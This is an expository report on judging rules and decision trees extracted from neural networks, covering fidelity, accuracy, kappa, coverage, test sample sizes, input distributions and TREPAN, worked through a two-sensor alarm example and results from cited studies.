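# Judging rules extracted from neural networks: fidelity, consistency, executable traces and the cost of checking

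## What is an extracted explanation, and what is it judged against?

Rule extraction means describing what a trained neural network does in a form people can read, usually a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a logic program. The first methods date from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has returned in recent years along with wider concern about how opaque neural networks are. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on methods for one common type of network alone.

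The motive has hardly changed in that time. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that people might never get the full use out of trained networks that came without any explanation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that a person can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. A description can meet one of these demands without meeting the other, for example by being easy to understand but wrong about the network.

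### What the network computes

A feedforward network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers move in one direction, from the input layer through any hidden layers to the output layer. Every unit after the input layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias.

net input = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + … + bias

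The unit then passes this total through an activation function. One long-standing choice is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It outputs the total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on a set of examples and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. Once training stops, the network is a fixed mathematical function. The exact trained network that an explanation is meant to describe is its *reference network*. It has to be the exact network because a second training run on the same data can produce different weights, and therefore a different function.

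A classifier also needs a decision procedure that turns the network's output numbers into a class, such as "answer yes if the output exceeds 0.5" or "choose the class whose output unit has the highest value". Craven points out that an extracted rule describes the network *together with* its decision procedure. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 may therefore make a correct rule false, even though the weights haven't changed.

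Although a network's weights are all available, reading them rarely explains the network, and Craven gives three reasons. First, there are too many weights. A typical network had hundreds or thousands in 1996, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) reports that networks often have millions. Second, hidden units combine inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Third, a feature that means something to a person may be spread across many hidden units, each of which also helps represent several other features.

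### Rules, trees and surrogates

A *rule* is a statement that whenever the input meets one condition, the network's output meets another. The most basic kind joins simple tests with "and", "or" and "not". An M-of-N rule applies when at least M out of N listed tests succeed, and an oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a number. A fuzzy rule uses words such as "high" and "low". A rule set's *coverage* is the share of inputs to which at least one of its rules applies.

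Craven illustrates what makes a rule correct with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, a bias of −9, and one unit that outputs 1 when its total is above 0. One extracted rule is that the output is 1 if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. Those three inputs and the bias give a total of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The third input can only raise this total and the fourth has zero weight, so the rule holds whatever their values. Without the condition on x5, the total can fall to −3, so the shorter rule is false.

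Three rules of this sort describe every case in which that network answers 1. Any network with a finite number of possible input combinations can be described exactly by rules, since in the worst case one can write a rule for each combination. Five yes/no inputs allow 32 combinations, but fifty allow about a million billion, which could require a list too long for anyone to read. When inputs vary continuously, an exact description is no longer guaranteed, at least for rules that test one input at a time.

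A decision tree classifies an input by starting at the root, where a test selects a branch, and continuing from test to test until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, note that each path from root to leaf translates into one if-then rule. A tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, whereas in an arbitrary set of rules, two rules may apply to the same input, or none.

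A tree or rule set built to imitate a reference network is called a *surrogate*. It is a separate model with its own way of computing an answer, so what we can learn from it about the network depends on how well it imitates the network.

### A two-input alarm

A toy case will make the later tests concrete. Two sensors give readings x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The network has a single ReLU unit with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1.2, so its output is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.2). The decision procedure raises an alarm when that output is above 0. Suppose that an extraction method has returned three rules:

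- Rule A: alarm if x1 and x2 both exceed 0.6.
- Rule B: no alarm if x1 is at most 0.6.
- Rule C: no alarm if x2 is at most 0.6.

When the readings are x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.7, the network adds them to get 1.5, and the bias lowers this to 0.3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The network gives an alarm because 0.3 is above 0. Both readings exceed 0.6, so rule A also gives an alarm. Rules B and C do not apply.

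So the network and the rules agree on this input, but that is weak evidence that they agree on the others. In a plot of the possible readings, the network's boundary is the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1.2, while the rules' boundary is made of segments parallel to the axes.

### Three ways to get rules out

Andrews and colleagues sorted extraction methods by how far they look inside the network, a property they named translucency. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) ranks it above the other headings of their taxonomy, because it settles the approach an algorithm takes. The survey's three families are these:

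- *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a closed box, feed it inputs, record its outputs, and learn rules from the pairs.
- *Decompositional* methods write rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combine them into rules that lead from the inputs to the final output.
- *Eclectic* methods mix the two, using knowledge of the weights or the architecture to help a learning algorithm find rules from input to output.

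Schaaf and colleagues use a typical pedagogical method. They train a network, run the training inputs through it, and fit a decision tree to the network's labels instead of the original ones. For the alarm, that would mean feeding in a few thousand pairs of readings, recording when the alarm sounded, and letting a tree learner find the thresholds. TREPAN, the algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), also grows a tree by querying the network. Such methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on models of any type, but their only evidence about the network is the answers it gave.

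Craven illustrates the decompositional approach with a network that has three hidden units. The first is active when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true. The output is active when any hidden unit is. Substituting the conditions for the hidden units into the condition for the output describes the network in terms of its inputs alone. This relies on each unit being either on or off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that methods of this family assume discrete activations after training, but a ReLU unit can output intermediate values such as 0.3 or 0.7.

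The alarm network has only one such unit, and anyone with access to its weights can read off the exact oblique rule: alarm if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.2. Rules A, B and C test one reading at a time, which makes them easier to understand but gives them a boundary of the wrong shape. Here the choice of rule language causes as much error as any choice of extraction method could.

The borders between the families are not very firm. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proposed validity interval analysis. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, this technique assigns a permitted range of activation to every unit and then refines those ranges, which seems to involve looking inside the network. Yet Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) classes it as a pedagogical method, which he defines as one whose rules map inputs directly to outputs.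 Zhou also mentions a fourth family, "compositional", which other researchers added in 1998, mainly for methods that turn recurrent networks into finite-state machines.

A method's family does not establish whether the rules it extracts are right. A method that uses every weight can still go wrong when it rounds activations to on or off, and a method that uses only outputs may happen to find a perfect description.

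### The criteria of 1995

The taxonomy of Andrews and colleagues has five headings: the form of the rules, translucency, the quality of the rules, the complexity of the extraction algorithm, and portability (how far a method depends on a particular architecture or training scheme). They list four criteria under quality, and Zhou still called these criteria the prevailing framework nine years later.

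| Criterion | The rules are compared with | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | the true answers | share of test inputs that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | the reference network | share of test inputs on which rules and network give the same output |
| Consistency | rules extracted after other training sessions | whether they classify test inputs alike |
| Comprehensibility | what a reader can take in | number of rules, and number of conditions per rule |

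The last measure is a stand-in, since it can be computed without anyone reading the rules. The alarm's three rules contain four conditions in total, which is a good score, but they would score just as well if all three were false. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a fifth quality, completeness, which is another name for coverage.

Unlike these four, complexity describes the work of extracting the rules rather than the rules themselves, so a method's speed doesn't show whether its rules are good. SUBSET, an early decompositional method, looks for combinations of incoming weights large enough to push a unit over its threshold. A unit with N inputs has 2 to the power N combinations, which is about a million for twenty inputs and a billion for thirty. In practice, as Duch describes, the search starts from the largest weights and caps the number of conditions. Pedagogical methods avoid this search,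 but Zhou cites a theoretical result that extraction is NP-hard in many cases, and that learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard too. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time.

### The network, the data or the reader

Zhou showed that extracted rules cannot, in general, maximise both accuracy and fidelity, which researchers had tried to do for years. When the network gets an input wrong, the rules can be faithful by repeating the mistake or accurate by giving the true answer, but not both. For example, if nothing was actually amiss at the earlier readings of 0.8 and 0.7, the network raised a false alarm, and Rule A repeats it. A rule set that raised no alarm there would be a better alarm but a worse description of the network.

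He resolves this by asking what the rules are for. Someone who wants to replace the network with something readable should judge the rules by accuracy alone, because the network was only a tool for finding good rules. Several researchers have found that the rules do better on new data than the network they came from. Someone who wants to keep the network and understand it should judge the rules by fidelity alone. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees and adds that for this second purpose, rules that outperform the network are a bad result because they may hide its limitations.

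Bewley also reports a simulated driving experiment in which the two goals require different trees. The largest decision trees imitated the original driving policies with more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A medium-sized tree would therefore be the better choice for driving, but not for investigating the original policy.

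I find no good reply to Zhou on this point in the later literature he influenced.

That remark is based only on Bewley's paper, not on a search of the field, so it should carry little weight. It is still fair to ask how accurate the network is, but one can test that directly, without any rules.

The human reader is a third standard, which is less settled because readers differ. Ras and colleagues distinguish six kinds: the engineers who design networks, the developers who build them into products, the owners of those products, the end users, the people whose data the system processes, and outside parties such as regulators. An engineer looking for a bug may want forty rules with exact thresholds, while a patient who wants to know why a system flagged her scan probably wants one. Because the same rule set can suit one reader and not another, any judgment of comprehensibility needs to specify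 the reader.

Fidelity can be judged without choosing a reader. Ras and colleagues call it arguably the most important property of an explanation, because an explanation that gets the network's input-output behaviour wrong cannot validly explain that behaviour to anybody. From here on, this report therefore focuses on the comparison with the reference network and discusses accuracy and readability only where they affect it.

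## How is agreement between the rules and the network measured?

The usual measure is fidelity. For a classifier, one runs the same test inputs through the rules and the reference network and counts the matches:

fidelity = number of test inputs with matching outputs ÷ number of test inputs

Zhou writes fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network give different outputs. The formula doesn't use the true answers, so one can measure fidelity on unlabelled inputs. The score depends on where the inputs come from, so their source needs to be reported with it.

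### When the output is a number

Some networks output a number, such as a price, and a surrogate will almost never match it exactly. The test then has to measure how close the two numbers are. A common choice is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between network and surrogate) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and their mean)

A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the network's mean output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses this score for linear surrogates of neural networks, and *φ-Table* (2025) uses it for a table of coefficients. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes it only on random variations of a single input, to measure local fidelity around that input.

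The alarm network also produces a number, which its decision procedure then converts to a yes or no. If the readings are spread evenly over the square of possible values, that number averages 0.4 where both readings exceed 0.6, and about 0.025 everywhere else. A surrogate that outputs these two averages has an R² of 0.70.

Fidelity scores are comparable only if they come from the same formula, because other formulas can give the same surrogate a very different score. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each difference between the network's output and the surrogate's by the larger of the two, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. The alarm network outputs exactly 0 on 68% of the square, where the surrogate outputs 0.025. The relative error there is 0.025 ÷ 0.025 = 1, the worst possible, so the surrogate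 cannot score above 32%. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better.

### What a score of 84% can hide

If readings are spread evenly over the square, we can calculate fidelity for the alarm's yes/no output from areas. The network sounds the alarm above the line x1 + x2 = 1.2, in a triangle with two sides of length 0.8 and an area of 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.32. Rule A sounds it in a smaller square with sides of 0.4, which has an area of 0.16 and lies entirely inside the triangle. The rules and the network therefore disagree on 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16 of the inputs, so fidelity is 84%.

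That sounds respectable, but the rules miss half of the network's alarms. A "rule set" that never raised an alarm would already score 68%, because the network is silent on 68% of inputs. Fidelity within each class makes the problem visible:

| Measure | Rules A, B and C | Constant "no alarm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | 84% | 68% |
| Fidelity where the network alarms | 50% | 0% |
| Fidelity where the network is silent | 100% | 100% |
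| Average of the two classes | 75% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0 |

Agreement can also be measured separately for each output of the rules. Whenever Rule A raises an alarm, the network does too. But when the rules give no alarm, the network still raises one 19% of the time (0.16 ÷ 0.84), which matters to an operator who relies on the rules.

The table's last row corrects for agreement by chance. Psychologists first used Cohen's kappa to compare two people's judgements. With observed agreement p_o and expected chance agreement p_e, the formula is:

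kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if the rules raised alarms just as often as now, but at random. The rules and the network would then both raise an alarm on 0.32 × 0.16 = 5.1% of inputs and both stay silent on 0.68 × 0.84 = 57.1%, so they would agree on 62.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.622) ÷ (1 − 0.622) = 0.58. The constant has a kappa of 0 because it agrees with the network only as often as chance would produce.

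Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On 2,034 cases of one type, they agreed 56.5% of the time, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.06.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the balance between the classes, as *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) mentions. Suppose that the rules always catch half of the network's alarms and never add a false one. If the network alarms on half of all inputs, kappa is 0.50. If it alarms on 2% of them, kappa rises to 0.66, and plain fidelity rises from 75% to 99%. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between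 the two sets of labels. It penalises constant predictions too, and the alarm rules score 0.64 on it. None of these summaries is as informative as the per-class figures, which take no extra work to report.

Fidelity can also be broken down by any grouping of inputs, including groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured fidelity separately for subgroups in several datasets and found significant gaps between the subgroups. An explanation with high overall fidelity may therefore describe the model's behavior much more accurately for one group than for another.

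### Inputs that no rule covers

Every pair of readings matches at least one of rules A, B and C, so their coverage is 100%. If we delete B and C, rule A covers only 16% of inputs, but it agrees with the network on all of those. Its fidelity is 100% if we count only covered inputs and 16% if we count uncovered inputs as failures. If we add a default answer of "no alarm", fidelity is 84% again.

All three conventions are defensible, but they can give very different scores. Suppose a rule set covers 80% of inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of those. It scores 95% if only covered inputs count, and 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% if uncovered inputs count as disagreements. If uncovered inputs get a default answer, the score is between 76% and 96%, depending on how often the default matches the network.

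Defaults are common. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes inTrees, a method that extracts rules from random forests (models that combine the predictions of many decision trees). inTrees tries its rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and falls back on a default prediction if none does. That is sensible if the rules have to make predictions, but it makes their value as an explanation harder to judge. With Rule A and a default, 68 of the 84 percentage points come from the default, which doesn't explain why the network stays silent. I would want coverage, agreement on covered inputs and the default's contribution reported separately.

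### How many test inputs are enough?

We could calculate the alarm's fidelity exactly because its regions have simple shapes. For most networks, we have to estimate fidelity from a sample, and the sample's size limits what we can conclude.

Suppose the rules and the network agree on all 300 inputs drawn independently from the stated distribution. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, though it may not be zero. A single disagreement among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

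Estimating a fidelity of unknown size takes many more tests. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the measured fidelity differs from the true one by more than some margin ε after n independent tests:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of error, the number of tests n must be at least ln(40) ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400. The inequality holds whatever the true fidelity is, so it can require more tests than needed. For a fidelity near 84%, the usual normal approximation gives about 5,200 tests.

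Both calculations assume that the rules were fixed before the test. If someone tries 100 rule sets on the same inputs and reports the best, its score will tend to overstate its agreement with the network. One remedy is to test the best set again on fresh inputs. Another is to use a sample large enough for all 100 estimates to be within one percentage point of their true values at once, which takes about 41,500 tests by the same inequality.

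Per-class figures also require enough inputs in each class. The network alarms on 32% of readings, so collecting 300 alarms takes about 940 random inputs. If the network alarmed on 1%, it would take 30,000. Nobody has to label these inputs, so collecting more mainly requires computing time, at least when there is a realistic source to draw from.

### Why similar accuracies do not establish fidelity

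Some papers check whether the rules and the network are about equally accurate, instead of comparing their answers input by input. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) does this for a system that translates a trained network into a logic program. It tests the system on two artificial tasks, each with ten input numbers between 0 and 1. In the XOR task, the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. Modified-XOR adds a third relevant number and is harder.

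Their best XOR network classified 96.3% of test inputs correctly, and its rules classified 94% correctly. They take such close accuracies as evidence of high fidelity, but do not count the inputs on which the network and the rules agree. With these accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of the inputs.

The network is wrong on 3.7% of inputs and the rules on 6%. Wherever the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, so they disagree on at most 3.7% + 6% = 9.7% of inputs and agree on at least 90.3%. Agreement is at this minimum if they never err on the same input.

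At the other extreme, the rules repeat every one of the network's errors. They still have 6% − 3.7% = 2.3% of errors left over, on inputs that the network gets right, and the two must disagree there. Agreement therefore cannot exceed 97.7%. In general, if both accuracies come from the same test inputs:

difference between the accuracies ≤ disagreement ≤ sum of the error rates

Applied to all ten of Trieu and Son's designs, the bounds come out as follows:

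| Task and design | Hidden units | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR 1 | 128 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 90.3–97.7% |
| XOR 2 | 128 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 89.2–98.8% |
| XOR 3 | 64 | 96.2% | 93.8% | 90.0–97.6% |
| XOR 4 | 128 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 88.7–97.7% |
| XOR 5 | 32 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 87.7–97.5% |
| Modified-XOR 1 | 128 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 75.3–91.5% |
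| Modified-XOR 2 | 16 | 90.8% | 82.6% | 73.4–91.8% |
| Modified-XOR 3 | 64 | 92.3% | 82.4% | 74.7–90.1% |
| Modified-XOR 4 | 32 | 90.3% | 80.7% | 71.0–90.4% |
| Modified-XOR 5 | 10 | 92.1% | 82.8% | 74.9–90.7% |

We can't tell from the accuracies whether the program for XOR design 1 or design 2 follows its network more closely. Design 2 has the smallest gap between its accuracies, 1.2 points, which suggests that it is the most faithful, but its guaranteed minimum agreement is lower than design 1's.

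The bounds on agreement widen as accuracy falls. Wang, Wang and Tang (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method*, extracted layered decision trees from a network that classified small colour photographs into ten categories. The network was right 48.8% of the time and the trees 32.8%. Those accuracies are compatible with any agreement from 0% to 84%, and Wang and colleagues measured 31.4%.

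### NN2Rules: full agreement and its price

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a decompositional method that reaches 100% fidelity by construction. The method divides the possible inputs into groups within which each ReLU unit behaves as a linear function, combines these groups layer by layer, and works out which class the network gives in each. It accepts only categorical inputs, so numerical inputs have to be binned first.

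They trained small networks, with hidden layers of six and three units, on four public datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable to buyers.

Because the full rule lists were long, Lal and Mithal also tested shortened lists of only the rules that applied to at least one training example. For comparison, they used an ordinary decision tree trained on the true answers and a simple version of TREPAN. This version learned from the network's answers to the training inputs but did not query the network on new ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the original algorithm.

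| Dataset | Fidelity of decision tree | Fidelity of TREPAN | Fidelity of shortened list | Rules in shortened list | Rules in full list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 94.1% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 553 | 12,802 |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 134 | 2,064 |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 242 | 280 |
| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 163 | 182 |

Comparing accuracies can make an extracted tree seem closer to the network than it is. On the Cars dataset, TREPAN's tree was 96.0% accurate and the network was 96.2% accurate, but they disagreed on 4.9% of the test inputs.

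Lal and Mithal also plotted fidelity against the number of rules. They sorted each full list by how many training examples each rule applies to, then added rules from the top. With no rules, the explanation outputs "no" for every input, like the constant alarm. On Adult Income, fidelity then rises steeply. About the first 4% of the rules bring it to 99.2%, and the last 0.8 points require more than 12,000 more rules. On Cars, fidelity rises slowly, and leaving out just 19 of the 182 rules lowers it by 5.5 points.

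The 12,802 rules for Adult Income describe the network perfectly, but there are too many for anyone to read. The training data has only 1,793 different "yes" cases, so a list of those cases would have had fewer entries. The shortened list of rules seems far more useful for this dataset. On Nursery and Cars, shortening removes few rules, and on Cars the shortened list describes the network slightly less well than TREPAN does.

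A further test measured fidelity only on inputs that the network got wrong, since people often want explanations to find out why a model fails. Fidelity fell sharply on some datasets. On Cars, TREPAN matched the network on 38.5% of the network's errors, and the shortened list matched it on 53.8%. On Nursery, the shortened list matched it on 53.1%, well below the 87.5% of both trees, so the method's advantage on errors is reliable only for the full lists.

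These error figures probably rest on very few cases. The three Cars percentages below 100 (38.5, 46.2 and 53.8) correspond to 5, 6 and 7 matches out of 13, which suggests that the network made only 13 errors on that test set. If so, these three results differ by at most two inputs, which is too few to rank the methods.

### Zhou's dilemma, and what can be said against it

Zhou's conflict between fidelity and accuracy arises when the network makes errors, because rules can either copy an error or correct it. Rules with 100% fidelity have the same accuracy as the network. Zhou had met this problem with an algorithm that produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another.

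His solution is to drop accuracy from the 1995 criteria when the rules are meant to explain the network, and to drop fidelity when they are meant to replace it. He keeps consistency and comprehensibility in both cases.

The argument is valid, but fidelity and accuracy conflict only on inputs the network gets wrong. Where the network is right, copying it and giving the true answer are the same thing, so any improvement there raises both scores. On Nursery, Lal and Mithal's network was wrong on 1.2% of test inputs, so rules that always gave the true answer would have had a fidelity of 98.8%. On Contraception, it was wrong on 35.3%, so the choice between fidelity and accuracy matters a great deal there.

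Dropping a criterion also throws away information. When there are only two classes, fidelity and the two error rates together determine how often the rules and the network are wrong on the same input:

share where both are wrong = (fidelity + network's error rate + rules' error rate − 1) ÷ 2

For TREPAN on Cars, this gives (0.951 + 0.038 + 0.040 − 1) ÷ 2, or about 1.45% of inputs. Since the network is wrong on 3.8% of inputs, the tree should reproduce about 38% of the network's errors, which fits the 38.5% that Lal and Mithal measured. This figure is useful for debugging the network, and it can't be calculated from fidelity or accuracy alone.

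Purposes can also overlap. An engineer might use the network to make decisions, use the rules to explain the network, and fall back on the rules if it fails. These rules need to be both faithful to the network and accurate. Zhou's advice works well for choosing between two rule sets when the purpose is clear, but it is weaker as advice about what to measure and report.

His separation of the two goals still guards against the common mistake of treating high fidelity as evidence of accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network closely, with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A plain linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so the surrogate predicted them less accurately than a model built without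 the network. This was one dataset, and Eshbaugh does not report the spread across repeated training runs for it, but it is enough to show that a surrogate can have high fidelity and much lower accuracy.

### Fidelity on other models and data

The fidelity that extracted rules can reach depends heavily on the rule language. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) compared six extraction methods on 20 problems. The paper's exact conversion, which turns a ReLU network into a tree that tests weighted sums of inputs, reached 100% fidelity on all of them. An ordinary tree learner, which tests one input at a time, ranged from 84.6% to 99.95%.

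Its lowest score came on the balance dataset, where it needed about 19 rules with three conditions each. Nguyen and colleagues' other new method also tests weighted sums but does not guarantee an exact match. It reached 97.5% on that dataset with about nine rules, although each had seven conditions.

Recent papers still report plain fidelity for small surrogates. *ReasonX* (2026) reports 92.1% fidelity on held-out data for a depth-three tree imitating XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and notes that deeper trees would have higher fidelity but produce more complex rules.

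Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard. They studied large networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. For each network they proposed a simple description, such as "take a weighted vote among the labelled rows". They call a description faithful only if it meets four conditions:

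- its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's;
- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's;
- kappa between the two sets of predicted classes is at least 0.8;
- it still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network that the description names.

The descriptions of the networks TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 passed on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets, respectively. The description of a third network, Mitra, fell short because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the network itself. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are conventional, but report that using somewhat different correlation and accuracy limits changed the counts by only a few datasets. The alarm rules, with a kappa of 0.58, would fail despite their 84% agreement.

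For TabPFNv2, the average correlation also fell as the number of classes grew, from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. An average over all 49 datasets therefore overstates how well the description matches the model on datasets with many classes.

The broadest recent comparison covers random forests rather than neural networks, but its scoring method also applies to networks. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods on 11 simulated tasks and 67 real datasets, and measured how often each explanation's predictions differed from the forest's. No method was best for every purpose. In the simulated classification tasks, two kinds of tree had the best average ranks for agreement with the forest, one trained on the forest's predictions and the other only on the true outcomes. Similarly, the ordinary decision tree in Lal and Mithal's study tied with TREPAN on Nursery. Two models that learn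 the same task well will agree on most inputs anyway, so high fidelity may owe little to the extraction method.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also compared the variables each explanation used with those the forest used. In two simulated regression tasks, the method whose use of variables was closest to the forest's agreed least with the forest's predictions. They conclude that matching predictions are not enough to explain a forest, because a surrogate can produce the same outputs from different variables.

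## How far does a fidelity score depend on the inputs it was measured on?

The alarm rules scored 84% on readings spread evenly over the square, but few machines produce readings like that. Suppose this machine is usually in its normal state, so that 95% of its readings are spread evenly over the region where both values are at most 0.6, and the other 5% are spread evenly over the rest of the square.

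In the normal region neither the network nor the rules raise an alarm, so they agree there. The rest of the square has an area of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The network alarms on half of it (0.32 ÷ 0.64) and Rule A on a quarter (0.16 ÷ 0.64). They therefore disagree on a quarter of the 5% of inputs that fall outside the normal region, or 1.25% of all inputs. Fidelity has risen to 98.75%, although the network and the rules haven't changed. Always answering "no alarm" would now score 97.5%. Out of 10,000 readings the network alarms on 250, and the rules still miss 125 of those.

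| Source of the readings | Fidelity of the rules | Fidelity of constant "no alarm" | Network alarms that the rules catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over the whole square | 84% | 68% | 50% |
| 95% normal, 5% elsewhere | 98.75% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Only outside the normal region | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Both sensors always equal, evenly from 0 to 1 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

A region that supplies 1% of the inputs can lower fidelity by at most one percentage point, even if the rules get every input in it wrong. An average therefore reveals least about the rarest states, which are the reason to have a monitoring system. Operators mostly need an explanation when an alarm sounds, or when it should have sounded but didn't. The network may also be least predictable in those states. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a key way models cause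 harm is by producing grossly unexpected outputs on inputs that are poorly represented in the training data.

The 98.75% figure still correctly measures how often the rules and the network will agree in ordinary operation, but it is a poor measure of whether the rules describe when the network raises an alarm.

### When inputs move together

The table's last row describes two sensors that measure the same quantity. The network and Rule A both raise an alarm exactly when the shared reading exceeds 0.6, so fidelity is perfect, even within each class. Suppose one sensor sticks at 0.5 while the other shows 0.8. The network adds the readings to get 1.3 and raises an alarm, but Rule B gives no alarm. The sensors never differed in the test data, so it could not expose this error.

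*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a more extreme example. A model uses only the second of two perfectly correlated inputs, and an explanation uses only the first. Fidelity is 100%, even though the explanation names the wrong input. If each input is positive half of the time and the two become independent, fidelity falls to 50%.

They also measured the effect on real data about bail, school graduation and diabetes. They built explanations of a five-layer network using data from one group, such as defendants in one state, and tested them on another group. The fidelity of rule sets from MUSE, an existing method, fell from 75% to 59% on the bail data, from 66% to 51% on the school data and from 79% to 61% on the health data. The first figure in each pair was measured on the data used to build the explanation, so overfitting may account for part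 of the fall. Testing on fresh inputs from the first group would have separated overfitting from the effect of changing groups.

### How TREPAN chooses its queries

A surrogate's builder also chooses inputs, and that choice affects where the surrogate is reliable. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree extractor, makes the choice unusually visible. Once the network has labelled the training inputs, TREPAN grows a tree from a single leaf, always splitting the leaf with the highest score:

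score = share of inputs reaching the leaf × (1 − fidelity within the leaf)

Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of a tree because each split divides the examples further. TREPAN avoids this by generating more inputs. In Craven's classification experiments, it added artificial inputs at every leaf to bring the sample there up to 10,000. Each artificial input satisfied all the tests on the path to that leaf and was labeled by the network. TREPAN then chose a test, often an M-of-N test, that separated the network's labels well.

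TREPAN concentrates its artificial inputs where real data is likely, because a tree small enough to read often can't be equally faithful everywhere. It estimates the distribution of each feature from the training examples and draws each feature's value separately. Craven calls drawing inputs evenly from the whole input space reasonable if one wants the tree to be equally faithful everywhere.

Drawing each input separately ignores any connection between them. On the mostly normal machine, each reading exceeds 0.6 about 3.1% of the time. Both exceed 0.6 in 1.25% of cases, but if they were independent, this would happen in only 0.1%. Out of 10,000 queries drawn this way at the top of the tree, about 10 would land where Rule A applies, instead of the 125 expected from the true share. TREPAN partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions further down the tree if a statistical test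 indicates that they have changed. Once the tree has split on whether x1 exceeds 0.6, x2 also exceeds 0.6 in 40% of the examples in the branch where x1 does.

The scoring formula has the same effect. Suppose a leaf predicts "no alarm" when x1 is at most 0.6 and x2 is above 0.6, a region where the network alarms a third of the time. With evenly spread readings, 24% of inputs reach the leaf, so its score is 0.08. On the mostly normal machine only 1.9% do, and the score drops to about 0.006. A leaf covering the normal region would then be split before it, even if that leaf disagreed with the network on only 0.7% of its inputs. The alarm network has no disagreement there, but a more complicated network might, and a tree with a size limit could then use up its splits before reaching the faults.

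Craven reports fidelity on six classification tasks:

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's trees |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes | 96.8% |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 96.0% |
| Finding protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% |
| Predicting stress in English words | 91.0% |
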